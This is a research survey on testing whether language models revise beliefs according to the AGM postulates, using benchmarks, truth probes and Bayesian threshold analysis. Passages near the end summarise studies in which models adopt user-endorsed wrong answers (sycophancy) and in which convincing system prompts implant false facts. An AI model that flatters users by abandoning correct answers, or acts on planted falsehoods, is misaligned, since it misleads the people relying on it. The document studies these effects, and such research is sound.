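*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test, a dataset called Belief-R. Each item starts with two premises that settle a conclusion. For example, a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one, so she will study late. The item then adds a third premise. In one version, she will study late if the library stays open, and in another, she will study late if she has textbooks to read. The model chooses between "she will", "she will not" and "she may or may not".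 The design comes from a 1989 psychology experiment, in which most people withdrew the conclusion after premises like the one about opening hours and kept it after premises like the one about textbooks. Belief-R counts these majority choices as correct.

Wilie and colleagues generated the items with GPT-4 models, had five people judge each one, and kept those on which at least four agreed. That left 1,074 items where the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it. A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the two groups. They tested about 30 models. Most of the smaller ones that could handle the first two premises got almost none of the withdrawal items right. The larger ones, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored about 50% at best, and models that did well on one group tended to do badly on the other. Asking them to reason step by step barely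 helped.

These models are old, but the dataset shows a problem any later test must solve. The premise about opening hours doesn't contradict anything the model has read, so vacuity requires the model to add it without giving up any earlier belief, and "she will study late" still follows. A model that always kept its conclusion would obey vacuity perfectly, yet it would score 0% on one group, 100% on the other and 50% overall. People withdraw the conclusion because they take the new sentence to mean that she can study late only if the library is open, which it doesn't literally say. Belief-R therefore measures whether models interpret conditionals as people do, but a test of the postulates needs scenarios whose premises imply exactly what the tester thinks they imply.

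*AGM-Bench*, an ICLR 2026 benchmark, uses 2,400 synthetic scenarios of controlled logical complexity. It covers success, consistency, inclusion, vacuity, extensionality and a condition it calls Preservation, along with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, which govern repeated revision. All seven models satisfied success and consistency at high rates but systematically violated inclusion and Preservation. Under repeated revision, they kept information that a later premise had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning-trained models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but deteriorated faster over a series of them. *AGM-Bench* examined only the models' answers, not their activations.

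*AGM-Bench* uses "preservation" to mean that unrelated beliefs stay stable. In the philosophical literature, it means that an agent keeps all its old beliefs when the premise does not contradict them, which is equivalent to vacuity given the other postulates. This second condition requires nothing when the premise does contradict an old belief. The agent that learns where Massaguassú is and forgets that Paris is in France therefore satisfies it, but violates the condition in *AGM-Bench*. This means the benchmark's most interesting failure is partly a failure of relevance, which the six basic postulates do not cover.

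Answers are also an uncertain guide to beliefs. When a model changes its answer after a user challenges it, it may have recomputed its response, taken on a different conversational role, or changed an internal commitment (*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, 2026). Answers can also depend on whether the questions are asked in one conversation or several. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the probabilities that models stated in separate conversations frequently violated extensionality and other laws of probability, while the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. The paper suggests that seeing its earlier judgments is enough to keep a model consistent, and that models are incoherent across conversations because they lack a persistent common representation. If so, a tester who asks every question in one conversation is partly measuring how well the model can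 agree with text it has just written.

### A design for activations

No published experiment appears to have tested a model's activations against the whole set of postulates. Schouten and colleagues came closest. They built error scores for several expectations about how a premise should move a probe score. Wilie and colleagues left probing hidden states to future work.

Other research on activations tests Bayesian updating instead. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tests whether a model that encodes a Bayesian belief uses it when it answers. The experiment mixes a vector v, which represents a chosen belief, into the residual stream h over eight successive layers, as h′ = 0.5h + 0.5v. The model's recommendation changed to the one the injected belief implied. The effect peaked around layers 15 to 22, where the belief was becoming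 decodable, and fell to chance in the upper layers. This is good evidence that the model used the belief, but it doesn't show, for instance, whether two wordings of the same premise have the same effect.

These studies supply most of what a test of the postulates needs. The test uses a fixed list of statements: the premise, its negation, a rule by which the premise implies some consequence, the consequence itself, and some unrelated facts. One frozen probe scores every statement before and after the premise is added to the context. Each statement should be run through the model separately, so that the model's earlier verdicts are never in its context.

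The tests always compare the model's score with its own earlier score. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests answers, also classifies each new fact by the model's own previous answer, whether or not that answer was correct. This suits the AGM theory, in which K contains whatever the agent believes. If a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and still believes it after a premise about a ferry, it has revised properly.

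Researchers often fit a probe on raw text but want to use it in a chat format, so they have to check that it still works there. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) does this by applying a probe fitted on raw text to held-out statements in the chat format, and reports an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. But a high AUROC does not guarantee that a score of 0.9 means the same thing in both formats.

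The scores therefore need calibration in the format of the test. Schouten and colleagues scale their probes so that the scores without a premise have the same variance for every probing method, which makes the methods comparable. Using a threshold also requires scores to match the proportion of statements that are true. For example, roughly 90% of the statements that score about 0.9 should be true. A tester can adjust the probe's scale and offset on statements with known truth values until this holds. Even then, the scores match how often the model's representation is right, which may differ from how confident the model is.

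Another of their choices would spoil a test of consistency. They average the scores of the affirmed and the denied version of a statement,

p(X) = ½(1 − p(x⁻) + p(x⁺)),

where x⁺ is the activation for "X is correct" and x⁻ the one for "X is incorrect". Swapping the two versions turns the result into 1 − p(X), so the scores of a statement and its negation always add up to 1, however incoherent the model is. The average is sensible for reducing noise, but here the tester has to score the two versions separately.

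The most important control is to replace the premise with meaningless text. When Schouten and colleagues used random characters, the scores from probes fitted to statements without premises often moved about as much as they did with the real premise. Random characters contain no claim, so this movement is measurement error. A tester should score every statement after several random strings of the same length as the premise, and count only changes clearly larger than those the strings produce. An unrelated but meaningful premise can reveal spurious revisions, and *DERELAB* includes neutral updates for this purpose. If a probe score moves much further after a neutral sentence than after random characters, the model may really be revising something it should leave alone.

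The last step is to choose the acceptance threshold t and treat a statement as believed when its score is at least t. The postulates then become comparisons between the statements believed before the premise and those believed after it.

| Postulate | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| Success | The premise scores below t after it enters the context. |
| Consistency | The statements at or above t after the premise cannot all be true. |
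| Inclusion | A statement rises to t or above although it does not follow from the premise and the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | The premise is compatible with the old beliefs, but an old belief, or something that follows from the old beliefs and the premise, scores below t afterwards. |
| Extensionality | Two logically equivalent wordings of the premise leave different statements at or above t. |
| Closure | A statement scores below t although it follows from statements at or above t. |

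### An invented example

The following numbers are made up for illustration. The context describes a harbour town, and the premise is "The bridge is closed". The linking rule is an either-or sentence because an ordinary "if" can mean more than its truth table specifies. The threshold is 0.9.

| Statement | Before | After random characters | After the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed. (premise) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
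| The bridge is open. (negation) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Either the bridge is open or the ferry is full. (rule) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| The ferry is full. (consequence) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Copper conducts electricity. (unrelated fact) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Before receiving the premise, the model believes the rule and the fact about copper. Its score for the bridge being open is 0.68, which is below the threshold, so it does not believe that the bridge is open. The premise is therefore compatible with its beliefs, and vacuity applies. Afterwards the premise scores 0.96, which satisfies success. The model does not believe both the premise and its negation, and their scores add up to 1.03, close to the earlier 0.98.

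The model violates vacuity in two ways. It should now believe that the ferry is full, since this follows from the premise and the rule, but the score is only 0.78. It has also lost its belief about copper, whose score fell by 0.13, whereas random characters lowered it by only 0.02. The missing belief about the ferry also violates closure, because the model still believes both sentences that imply it.

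The violations in the table come from a theory of all-or-nothing belief, to which the tester has added a threshold. Hase and colleagues instead use Bayesian theory, which handles degrees of belief, as their standard. Before concluding that the model revises badly on both counts, one should therefore ask how a perfect Bayesian would do on the same test.

### How a perfect Bayesian does on the test

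In *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, Shear and Fitelson (2018) model an agent that has coherent probabilities, updates them by conditionalization, and believes any statement whose probability is at least a threshold t, where t is above ½. Philosophers call this link between belief and probability the Lockean thesis. After learning E, the agent believes exactly those statements X for which P(X | E) ≥ t.

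This agent always satisfies success, because P(E | E) = 1. It also satisfies extensionality, because logically equivalent statements have the same probability and conditionalizing on either gives the same result.

Inclusion also holds, which is less obvious. A Bayesian can become confident in X because E is good evidence for it, without E implying it, so one might expect beliefs that go beyond the logical consequences of E and the old beliefs. The explanation lies in the statement "not E or X":

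P(¬E ∨ X) = 1 − P(E ∧ ¬X) ≥ 1 − P(E ∧ ¬X)/P(E) = P(X | E).

The inequality holds because dividing by P(E), which is at most 1, cannot make the subtracted term smaller. If X reaches the threshold after the agent learns E, then "not E or X" had already reached it, and X follows from that belief and E.

To test inclusion fairly, the tester therefore has to include "not E or X" in the list of statements for every X that might become a belief. If the model comes to believe that the ferry is full, and the tester never scored "Either the bridge is open or the ferry is full", the new belief would look like a violation of inclusion, although the model may already have had the premises for it.

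Vacuity is the postulate on which the Bayesian and AGM agents differ. Shear and Fitelson illustrate this with an urn of ten objects: four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. An object is drawn at random, and the Bayesian agent's threshold for belief is 0.85. Apart from trivial truths, the agent believes only that the object is not red or is a circle, which has a probability of 0.9 because only the red square would make it false. The agent then learns that the object is red. This is compatible with its belief, so vacuity requires it to keep the belief and conclude that the object is a circle. But only two of the three red objects are circles, so the probability of the old belief falls to 2/3 and the agent drops it. Its beliefs were consistent and closed under logical consequence before and after the update.

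How far can such a belief fall? Since P(E ∧ ¬X) is at most 1 − P(X),

P(X | E) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(X))/P(E).

If the agent already believed both E and X, both probabilities are at least t, and the right-hand side is at least

1 − (1 − t)/t = (2t − 1)/t.

For t = 0.9 this bound is 0.889. It is reached when E and X each have probability exactly 0.9 and their conjunction has probability 0.8. The agent then loses its belief in X by learning E, which it already believed. The score can fall below the threshold by at most (1 − t)²/t, which is 0.011 for t = 0.9, 0.05 for t = 0.8 and 0.129 for t = 0.7.

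The same bound shows when learning a believed E could make the agent believe the opposite of something it believed before. To believe ¬X, it needs P(X | E) ≤ 1 − t. This is impossible if the lower bound is already above 1 − t:

(2t − 1)/t > 1 − t, or t² + t − 1 > 0, or t > (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

The number is the inverse of the golden ratio. Reversals can happen when t is below it. For example, let t = 0.6, and let E and X each have probability 0.6 and their conjunction 0.2. The agent believes E and believes X. After learning E, it gives X probability 1/3 and ¬X probability 2/3, so it now believes ¬X.

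Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, confirm that of five orthodox principles about learning something compatible with one's beliefs, only this one holds on the Lockean view, and only with a threshold above about 0.62. The agent must already have believed the premise. If the premise was merely compatible with the agent's beliefs, a reversal is possible even with a high threshold. In a case adapted from theirs, an agent holds a deck that has a 0.86 probability of being fair and a 0.14 probability of consisting of 52 aces of spades. With t = 0.85, the agent believes that the deck is fair. The probability that the next card will not be the ace of spades is about 0.84, so the agent does not quite believe that. When the next card turns out to be the ace of spades, the probability of the trick deck rises to about 0.89, and the agent now believes that the deck is not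 fair.

Closure and consistency can also fail. Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.9 and an agent learns that a lottery has 20 tickets and one winner. It gives each ticket a probability of 0.95 of losing, so it believes of each ticket that it will lose. It also believes that one of them will win. These 21 beliefs cannot all be true. They imply that tickets 1, 2 and 3 will all lose, but the agent does not believe this, because its probability is 0.85, which is below the threshold.

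### Whether to blame the threshold or the postulates

Changing the threshold t is unlikely to avoid these problems. Gärdenfors showed that an agent with t = 1 satisfies all six postulates, but a probe score comes from a sigmoid and never reaches 1. Shear and Fitelson show that thresholded conditionalization also satisfies all six when t is above ½ but no higher than 0.618, provided the agent's old beliefs are consistent and closed. A long list of moderately confident scores will rarely be closed. With t = 0.6, for example, two independent statements at 0.7 are both beliefs, but their conjunction, at 0.49, is not. A tester who chose t = 0.6 to preserve vacuity would therefore mostly find violations of closure, and would also lose the guarantee against reversals.

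Goodman and Salow's rule for turning probabilities into beliefs partly solves the problem. They define belief relative to a question. The agent goes through the possible answers from most to least probable until their total probability reaches t, includes any answers tied with the last one, and believes that the truth is among them. In the lottery all tickets tie, so the agent has no opinion about which ones will lose, and the inconsistency disappears. The agent also never loses a belief by learning something it already believed. But the rule makes beliefs closed and consistent by construction, whatever the activations, so a tester who applied it to probe scores could no longer test closure or consistency.

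Vacuity still fails. In Goodman and Salow's main example, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and the threshold is 0.99. The agent believes that heads will come up within the first seven flips, which has a probability of 127/128, or about 0.992. The first flip is tails. Heads now has to come up within the next six flips, which has a probability of 63/64, or about 0.984, so the agent gives up the belief. Goodman and Salow think the agent is right to do so. In later work, *Belief revision normalized*, they argue that the logic of rational belief revision is much weaker than philosophers usually suppose.

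Preservation can also fail when degrees of belief are not probabilities. In *Threshold-based belief change*, Raidl and Rott use ranking theory, which grades possibilities by how implausible they are and has different rules of calculation from probability theory. They set the threshold for belief below the extreme and find that many of the AGM postulates still hold, but Preservation does not.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory preserves vacuity by requiring more for belief than a high probability. The probability must also be one that would stay high after the agent learned anything compatible with its beliefs. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* applies a condition of this type to models that change their answers when a user challenges them. If the first answer expressed a stable belief, the challenge was compatible with everything the model believed, and the model updated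 by conditioning, then a later answer to the contrary does not express what the model believes. Goodman and Salow object that stability permits far too few beliefs. In the coin example, the only substantive belief it allows about the number of flips is that there will be just one.

The two sides disagree about whether evidence that doesn't contradict an agent's beliefs can ever be a reason to give one up. An AGM agent gives up beliefs only when the premise contradicts them, which Shear and Fitelson regard as a taste for risk. Suppose a true belief adds r to the agent's score and a false one subtracts w, with w greater than r. The agent maximizes its expected score by believing whatever has a probability of at least w/(r + w), so if w is nine times r, the threshold is 0.9. For consistent and closed beliefs, the range in which AGM and thresholded conditionalization agree corresponds to w being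 at most about 1.618 times r. An agent with a higher ratio has reason to give up some beliefs that vacuity would require it to keep.

A test on probe scores does not require settling this dispute. Not everyone agrees that it is irrational for a language model to drop a belief as a perfect Bayesian would, so the tester should not count this as a clear failure.

### What a threshold can excuse

At any threshold t above ½, a model makes an error if it scores both a statement and its negation at or above t, since their probabilities should add up to 1. So does a model that gives different results for equivalent wordings, or one that comes to believe X after being given premise E when "not E or X" scored below t beforehand. If t is above 0.618, it is also an error for the model to reverse a belief after being given a premise it already believed.

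A failure of the success postulate may be excusable for a reason unrelated to where the tester put the threshold. Setting the new probability of E to P(E | E) = 1 assumes that the agent has learned E with certainty. Under Jeffrey conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for uncertain evidence, a premise can become more probable without reaching the threshold. A low score for the premise may therefore mean that the model gave the source limited credit, which would excuse the failure.

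Whether the threshold t excuses inconsistent beliefs or missing consequences depends on how many statements are involved. If n statements cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. When all n are beliefs, each of these probabilities is at most 1 − t, so n must be at least 1/(1 − t). With t = 0.9, a lottery therefore needs at least ten tickets before a model with coherent probabilities can believe of each ticket that it will lose. A model that believes a premise, a rule and the denial of what they imply has only three inconsistent beliefs, too few for the threshold to excuse. By the same reasoning, a consequence of n beliefs has a probability of at least 1 − n(1 − t). When t = 0.9, the threshold can therefore excuse a score as low as 0.8 for a consequence of two beliefs, but no lower.

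Lost beliefs need the most care, because the bound 1 − (1 − P(X))/P(E) depends heavily on how probable the premise was. If the premise scored 0.9 beforehand, a belief at 0.97 should not fall below 0.967. If the premise scored 0.02, as "Paris is in Australia" might, the bound is negative and a perfect Bayesian could lose almost any belief. The tester can calculate P(X | E) directly by scoring "E and X" before giving the model the premise and dividing by the score of E, although the division magnifies errors when E scores low. If the model already believed the premise and "E and X" scored at least t, a coherent agent would keep X. Unrelated facts, such as the one about copper, are simpler to test because learning E should not change their probability.

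In the harbour example, the rule scored 0.93 before the premise, which leaves a probability of 0.07 that the bridge is closed and the ferry is not full. Dividing this by 0.30, the score for the bridge being closed, gives a probability of 0.23 that the ferry is not full if the bridge is closed. A Bayesian who learned that the bridge is closed would therefore assign a probability of about 0.77 to the ferry being full. The model's score of 0.78 is very close to this, even though it violates vacuity.

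The same Bayesian would give the rule a probability of 0.77 too, because once the bridge is closed, the rule is true only if the ferry is full. It would therefore stop believing the rule, just as the agent with the urn gave up its belief. The model kept the rule at 0.91. With the premise at 0.96, coherence requires a score of at least 0.96 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.87 for the full ferry. The model's score was 0.78, and the shortfall is more than twice the 0.04 by which random characters moved that score. Either the rule's score is too high or the consequence's is too low, and we can't tell which from these scores alone. The threshold doesn't justify the loss of the belief about copper either. Even if copper and the bridge were related, a Bayesian who started from 0.97 could not have gone below 0.90.

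## Success: whether a stated premise comes to be represented as true

The success postulate requires an agent to believe p after revising by p. Researchers can test this directly by putting the premise in the context and checking whether its own probe score reaches the threshold t. They can also test it indirectly by checking whether the scores of statements that depend on the premise change as they should if it were true. The direct test is closer to the postulate, but the indirect test is harder to pass by copying the input. Schouten and colleagues used the indirect test.

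### Affirmed and denied premises

The experiments used two datasets. SNLI pairs a description of a picture with a second statement, which the description entails, contradicts or leaves open. The model isn't given the picture, so it can't know beforehand what the picture shows. EntailmentBank combines grade-school science questions with the facts needed to answer them. In one item, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. The hypothesis is that a particular answer is correct. It follows from the premises if that answer is right and contradicts them if it is wrong. A model may already know the facts in EntailmentBank.

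Each premise and hypothesis appears in a sentence that describes it as "correct" or "incorrect", so changing one word turns an affirmed premise into a denied one. Schouten and colleagues ran Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OLMo 7B (with and without instruction tuning) on hypotheses with affirmed premises, denied premises or no premises. They fitted some probes on hypotheses without premises and others on hypotheses with affirmed premises. The probes fitted without premises give the fairer test, because the others were fitted to labels that mark a hypothesis as true when the text above it implies it, which is close to what the test is meant to establish.

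The basic measurement is the premise effect,

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h),

where p(h) is the score of the hypothesis alone and p(h; q⁺) its score after the affirmed premise. The effect should be positive if the premise entails the hypothesis and negative if it contradicts it. The wrong-direction score adds up the effects that have the wrong sign. A model that ignored every premise would get a perfect zero, so the score means little without the size of the premise effect.

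Two further scores, E3 and E4, concern denied premises. Suppose the text calls it incorrect that New York is in the northern hemisphere. A model that takes the text at its word now has less reason to answer December. A model that relies on its own view of the premise should ignore the denial and score December as highly as before. E3 measures departures from taking the text at its word, and E4 measures departures from relying on one's own view. If r is the effect of the denied premise divided by the effect of the affirmed one,

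r = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE,

then E3 = max{r, 0} and E4 = |r − 1|. E3 is zero only when r is zero or negative, and E4 only when r is 1, so no model can score zero on both. Their sum is exactly 1 when r lies between 0 and 1, and larger otherwise. If r is above 1, denying the premise supports the hypothesis more than affirming it does, which neither policy can justify. (Two other scores, E1 and E2, measure the effects of random and unrelated premises.)

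These are the average scores from logistic-regression probes on Llama 2 7B, each at its most accurate layer.

| Dataset and how the probe was fitted | Entailed, premise affirmed | Entailed, premise denied | No premise | Contradicted, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
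| SNLI, without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The no-premise average combines entailed and contradicted hypotheses. On EntailmentBank, the model may have favoured the right answers even without premises, so the gap between 0.50 and 0.78 may not be entirely due to the premises. Comparing affirmed with denied premises is a cleaner test because only one word changes. With the probe fitted without premises, changing that word made a difference of 0.19 for entailed hypotheses and 0.17 for contradicted ones, both in the right direction. E3 was 0.21 and E4 was 1.36, so the model was much closer to accepting the premises as stated than to relying on its own view.

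A false sentence might make the model less confident in general, which would explain the result without any reasoning from the premise. Ravfogel and colleagues found that false text at the start of a prompt biases a model's later predictions, and that their toy model uses its truth direction to adjust its confidence. EntailmentBank's premises are true, so a sentence denying one is false. A general loss of confidence would lower the scores of right answers and raise those of wrong answers, which is what happened. Denying an unrelated truth would help separate the two explanations, and Schouten and colleagues included prompts of this type in their data.

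On SNLI, the denied description raised entailed hypotheses slightly more than the affirmed one did (0.71 against 0.67). With the probe fitted on premises, E4 fell to 0.28. The probe seems more likely to be responding to the content of the description, whether or not the text endorses it, than to the model's own belief about the premise. Such a drop would normally suggest the latter, but the model can't have a belief about a picture it has never seen.

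A statement that children are wet fits a description of children playing in water, even when the description is labelled incorrect. This is partly reasonable, since a description can be incorrect in one detail (there might be five children, not four) and leave the hypothesis likely. But that cannot explain why a denial would support the hypothesis more than an affirmation. Schouten and colleagues suspect the cause is cues in SNLI's hypotheses, which allow a classifier to guess the label without the premise. The larger Llama 2 model also barely distinguished the two cases on SNLI, with 0.86 for affirmed descriptions and 0.82 for denied ones.

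In the later layers of OLMo 7B, instruction tuning caused a shift towards E4 errors on EntailmentBank, meaning that the model's scores depended more on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues conclude that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

### Moving a premise along the truth direction

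If a model uses its acceptance of the premise to judge the hypothesis, changing the premise's position on the truth direction should change the hypothesis's position too. Schouten and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 13B. They shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards falsity at layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. Each shift equalled the distance between the average true and average false activations. They left the text unchanged and measured the hypothesis's position along the same direction.

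Entailed hypotheses lost up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted hypotheses gained. The gain is evidence that the added vector did not just leak from the premise into later tokens, since a leak would have lowered both groups. The effect is modest, however. On the same model, with mass-mean probes, changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the premises lowered entailed hypotheses by 15 to 28 points, so the truth direction probably accounts for only part of a premise's effect on the model.

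### False premises in a newer model

Llama 2 and OLMo 7B are small and several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a current model. The experiment also provides little evidence about the hardest case for the success postulate, a premise that contradicts what the model already believes.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied that case in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared several ways of giving a model a false belief, including describing the falsehood in the system prompt. For this method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers reported results for the most effective. The 24 falsehoods ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, to "egregious" claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

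They fitted a truth probe to general-knowledge questions and applied it to statements of the false fact and the true one. A case succeeded only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. Prompting had a high success rate in most categories, but not for the egregious claims. The prompted models also used the false facts in related tasks. For example, they used the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F when writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting therefore did well on both forms of the test, although the evidence about consequences comes from the models' answers rather than their activations.

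Slocum and colleagues nevertheless conclude that prompted models don't genuinely believe the false facts, because the models often abandoned them when told to answer from common sense or when another model argued against them. This doesn't settle whether the success postulate holds, because a message saying that the model has learned something false is itself new information, and an agent that accepts it has revised its beliefs a second time. The researchers also trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, and these worked for most of the facts, but they point out that a model can represent a statement differently without disbelieving it.

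They fitted their probes to the edited model instead of freezing them beforehand, which is a weakness for present purposes. But freezing a probe is riskiest when the premise is false. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Adarsh and colleagues found that passages contradicting the model's knowledge turned the truth vector about 22 degrees further than random characters did, compared with 2 degrees for passages that agreed with it. A frozen probe could therefore give a false premise a low score even if the model represents it as true, so true and false anchor statements are especially important here.

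### When an agent may refuse a premise

If a model reads that gravity follows an inverse cube law and doesn't believe the claim, it violates the success postulate, but few people would call the model irrational. Success is the most disputed of the six postulates because of cases like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several revision operations that can reject their input.

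Credibility-limited revision uses a set C of credible sentences. The agent revises by p in the usual way if p is in C, and otherwise leaves her beliefs unchanged. In screened revision, which David Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent has a set of core beliefs that are immune to revision, and she accepts p only if it is consistent with them.

Selective revision allows an agent to accept part of a premise. A function f replaces p with something weaker that follows from it, and the agent revises by that:

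K∘p = K∗f(p).

For example, someone who hears that a three-metre heron is standing on the pier might accept only that there is a heron on the pier.

These operations make refusal testable. If a model refuses a premise outright, credibility-limited revision requires the scores of the premise's consequences to stay the same. If it accepts part of the premise, only the scores of what follows from that part should change. The model clearly fails if the premise's score stays near 0.05 while the scores of its consequences change as if it were true. The results for egregious facts look more like a coherent refusal, since prompting was less effective there on both the truth probe and the practical tasks.

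### Premises from uncertain sources

Refusal can also be a matter of degree. Delgrande, in *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence*, models an agent that receives reports from a source of known reliability q. The source reports p with probability q if p is true and with probability 1 − q if it is false. By Bayes' rule, after one report

P′(p) = q·P(p) / [q·P(p) + (1 − q)·(1 − P(p))].

As under Goodman and Salow's rule, the agent keeps just enough of the most probable possibilities for their total probability to reach a threshold c, and rules out the rest.

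This agent need not satisfy success. In Delgrande's example, c is 0.9, q is 0.8 and the premise a starts at 0.5. One report raises a to 0.8, and the agent believes only that either a or another statement, b, is true. A second report raises a to 0.94, and the agent then believes a. In general, an agent will accept p after enough independent reports unless it starts by giving p zero probability. If the source is nearly certain to be right, relative to how improbable the premise is, all the AGM postulates hold again.

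The formula is simpler in terms of odds, P/(1 − P), because each independent report multiplies the odds of p by q/(1 − q). Repeating the same sentence in a prompt does not add independent reports. With t = 0.9, a premise that starts at 0.30 reaches the threshold after one report if the source is at least about 95% reliable. A premise that starts at 0.02 needs one report from a source that is about 99.8% reliable, or five independent reports from a source that is 80% reliable.

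Partial acceptance also has exact implications for consequences. The report changes the probability of p but not the probability of another statement H given p or given ¬p, so

P′(H) − P(H) = [P(H | p) − P(H | ¬p)] · [P′(p) − P(p)].

In the harbour example, the scores before the premise imply a probability of 0.77 that the ferry is full if the bridge is closed, and 0.24 if it is open. Suppose an unreliable source raises the score for "The bridge is closed" from 0.30 to only 0.60. The score for the full ferry should then rise from 0.40 to about 0.56. A rise to 0.77 would mean that the model reasons as if the premise were certain, even though it scores the premise at only 0.60. Comparing the model's score with these values requires no threshold.

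### How models weigh a claim against what they know

Current models respond to the apparent reliability of a source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim endorsing a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim's source seemed credible, and increasingly often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's.

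The models differed greatly in how easily they changed their answers. In a comparison where half the claims were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's claims and 98% of those from credible sources, while Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 would score much lower on a test of success, but it may only have held its original answers more firmly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain differences between models.

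A model can change its answer out of sycophancy without changing its belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore told the models in one condition that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim still had about as much influence. This makes sycophancy a less likely explanation, but it doesn't establish what the models represented as true.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) took activations from the reasoning of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, inserted them into a separate run with a neutral prompt, and checked which answer the model then named. They call the share of layers and positions that produced an answer its "belief dominance". They varied whether a false claim came from Encyclopedia Britannica or an anonymous Reddit post, and whether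 the prompt told the model to trust the user or itself. Manipulations of this type significantly changed the dominance of the true and false answers, and strengthening one answer internally changed the final choice in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. An answer can have high dominance without being represented as true, because it may be easy to decode just because the prompt mentions it. Their controls therefore include prompts that mention the false answer without asserting it, and a test of success needs the same control.

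Different signs of authority may act through a common mechanism. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) estimates separate directions in the activations of Qwen and Llama models for authoritative wording, source credibility, cited evidence and consensus. In a single task about colours, steering along one cue's direction made the models follow the context more on prompts built around the other cues. In Qwen, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered behaviour by only about 0.01. Stating a premise more emphatically may therefore not make it more credible to the model.

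A fair test has to fix who asserts the premise, how reliable that source is and how probable the model considered the premise beforehand. If two sources appear together, their order should also vary, as in the prompts of *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), which set a user's claim and a document's claim against stored knowledge. The tester can then have the same source assert premises with very different starting scores. On Delgrande's model, each report from a source with reliability q adds log(q/(1 − q)) to the log odds of the premise, whatever the starting score. For a calibrated probe, the log odds are the sigmoid's input. A source that is 80% reliable should therefore raise a score of 0.02 to 0.08, one of 0.30 to 0.63 and one of 0.90 to 0.97.

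A model whose scores followed this pattern would fail the success postulate on many premises while treating its source consistently. Delgrande's agent knows how reliable its source is, but a model usually has to estimate this, so smaller shifts for incredible premises would not necessarily be mistakes. For example, a reasonable reader would begin to doubt an encyclopedia if one of its entries stated that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

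## Premises that are supposed, fictional or spoken in a role

Delgrande's sources, reliable or not, all present their reports as true. Much of what a language model reads is not presented as true. For example, an exercise may open with "suppose the bridge is closed", a user may ask for a story about people who live inside the sun, or a system prompt may tell the model to answer as Charles Darwin. A reader who came to believe these premises from such text would be making a mistake, so a model that gives them low truth scores has not failed the success postulate.

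| How the premise enters | What the agent should accept | What should not change |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion by a trusted source | The premise and its consequences | Beliefs on which the premise has no bearing |
| Supposition | The premise and its consequences, within the supposition | Beliefs about the actual world |
| Fiction | That the premise holds in the story | Beliefs about the premise outside the story |
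| Role-play | That the character holds the premise | The player's own view of it |

Fiction needs only a small adjustment to the postulates. Someone who reads *Peter Pan* should come to believe that Peter Pan can fly in the story, without changing her other beliefs about flight. The success postulate applies to the sentence prefixed with "in the story". Researchers differ in how they label the sentence without this prefix. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) counts "Peter Pan can fly" as a fictional truth, while *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional places, drugs and words as neither true nor false. A probe may learn either convention from its training labels, so a tester should score two versions of the sentence, one beginning "in the story" and one beginning "in reality".

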